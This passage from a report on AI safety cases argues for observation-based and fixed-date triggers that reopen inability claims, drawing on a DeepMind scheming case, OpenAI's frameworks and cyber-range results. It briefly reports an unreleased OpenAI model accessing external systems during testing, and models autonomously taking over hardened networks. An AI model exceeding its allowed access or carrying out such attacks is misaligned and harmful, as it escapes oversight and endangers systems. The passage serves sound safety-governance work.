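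Tying the claim to a configuration catches new models and new tools, but it misses changes that leave the configuration the same. One of the team's entries records the worry that the agent could become more capable as it accumulates context and grows familiar with the code and its reviewers. That would not change any setting, so it would not prompt a new evaluation. A newly published jailbreak would not prompt one either, because the system itself stays the same. The register therefore also needs triggers based on what people observe.

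The reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case said it lacked this kind of trigger. The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card describes a safety margin, under which DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will stay below the dangerous level. But situational awareness makes a model more useful, so DeepMind was working to increase one of the abilities whose absence the case relied on. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate the case.

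A trigger for reopening a defeater should meet the test that Barrett and colleagues set for conditions under which a decision-maker would change a recommendation. It has to be concrete and measurable, and it has to affect an important claim. "A tester without specialist skills finds the jailbreak" passes this test. "If new risks emerge" is too vague, because someone can always argue that a risk isn't new.

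Legal duties add fixed dates for review. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company will comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act. According to Blockport, OpenAI commits under the European rules to reconsider its reports on each model at least every six months and to revise them when the model's capabilities or integrations change. OpenAI will also update the framework as its processes and the legal requirements change.

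A fixed review date means someone has to recheck the claim even if nobody has noticed a problem. But fixed dates alone are a slow way to catch problems. If a claim becomes false at a random time between two reviews six months apart, the developer will rely on it for another three months on average.

An incident can reopen many entries at once. In August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company then tightened its controls on research systems, paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began rewriting its safety rules. If the new rules change a threshold, every doubt that someone accepted under the old one needs to be reviewed again.

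### How quickly can an inability claim lapse?

Claims that a model is unable to carry out a cyberattack can quickly become outdated. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended range. On 1 December, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest range, a hardened company network, without help and in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded on that range. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

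Suppose a safety case had used Sol's failures to support the claim that OpenAI's best model can't take over a hardened network unaided. Astra's success makes that claim false, because "OpenAI's best model" now refers to Astra, but it doesn't invalidate Sol's test results. A claim that named Sol would be unaffected, though it wouldn't help anyone decide whether to release Astra. An inability claim should therefore name the model and version it covers, so that nobody mistakenly applies it to the next one.

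The institute ran its tests with the models' safeguards off, which is the right condition for an inability argument. But the task was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A developer could reasonably ask for a repeat without the error and with defenders present. Until someone runs it, the developer shouldn't keep treating the original inability claim as supported.

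OpenAI had reached its own conclusion three months before the institute published. At first it said only that Astra might reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met that level, meaning that with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. As a defeater, the first statement was enough to leave an inability claim for Astra unsupported, and the September finding rebutted the claim. A developer that reviewed a similar claim only in April and October would have relied on the April review throughout September.

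Barrett and colleagues (2026) expect that inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable systems. If a model's safety case still relies on one, a trigger should reopen the claim before it fails. For example, the developer could reopen the claim about hardened networks as soon as any model beats a weakly defended network, as happened in April, instead of waiting for a model to beat the hardest range.
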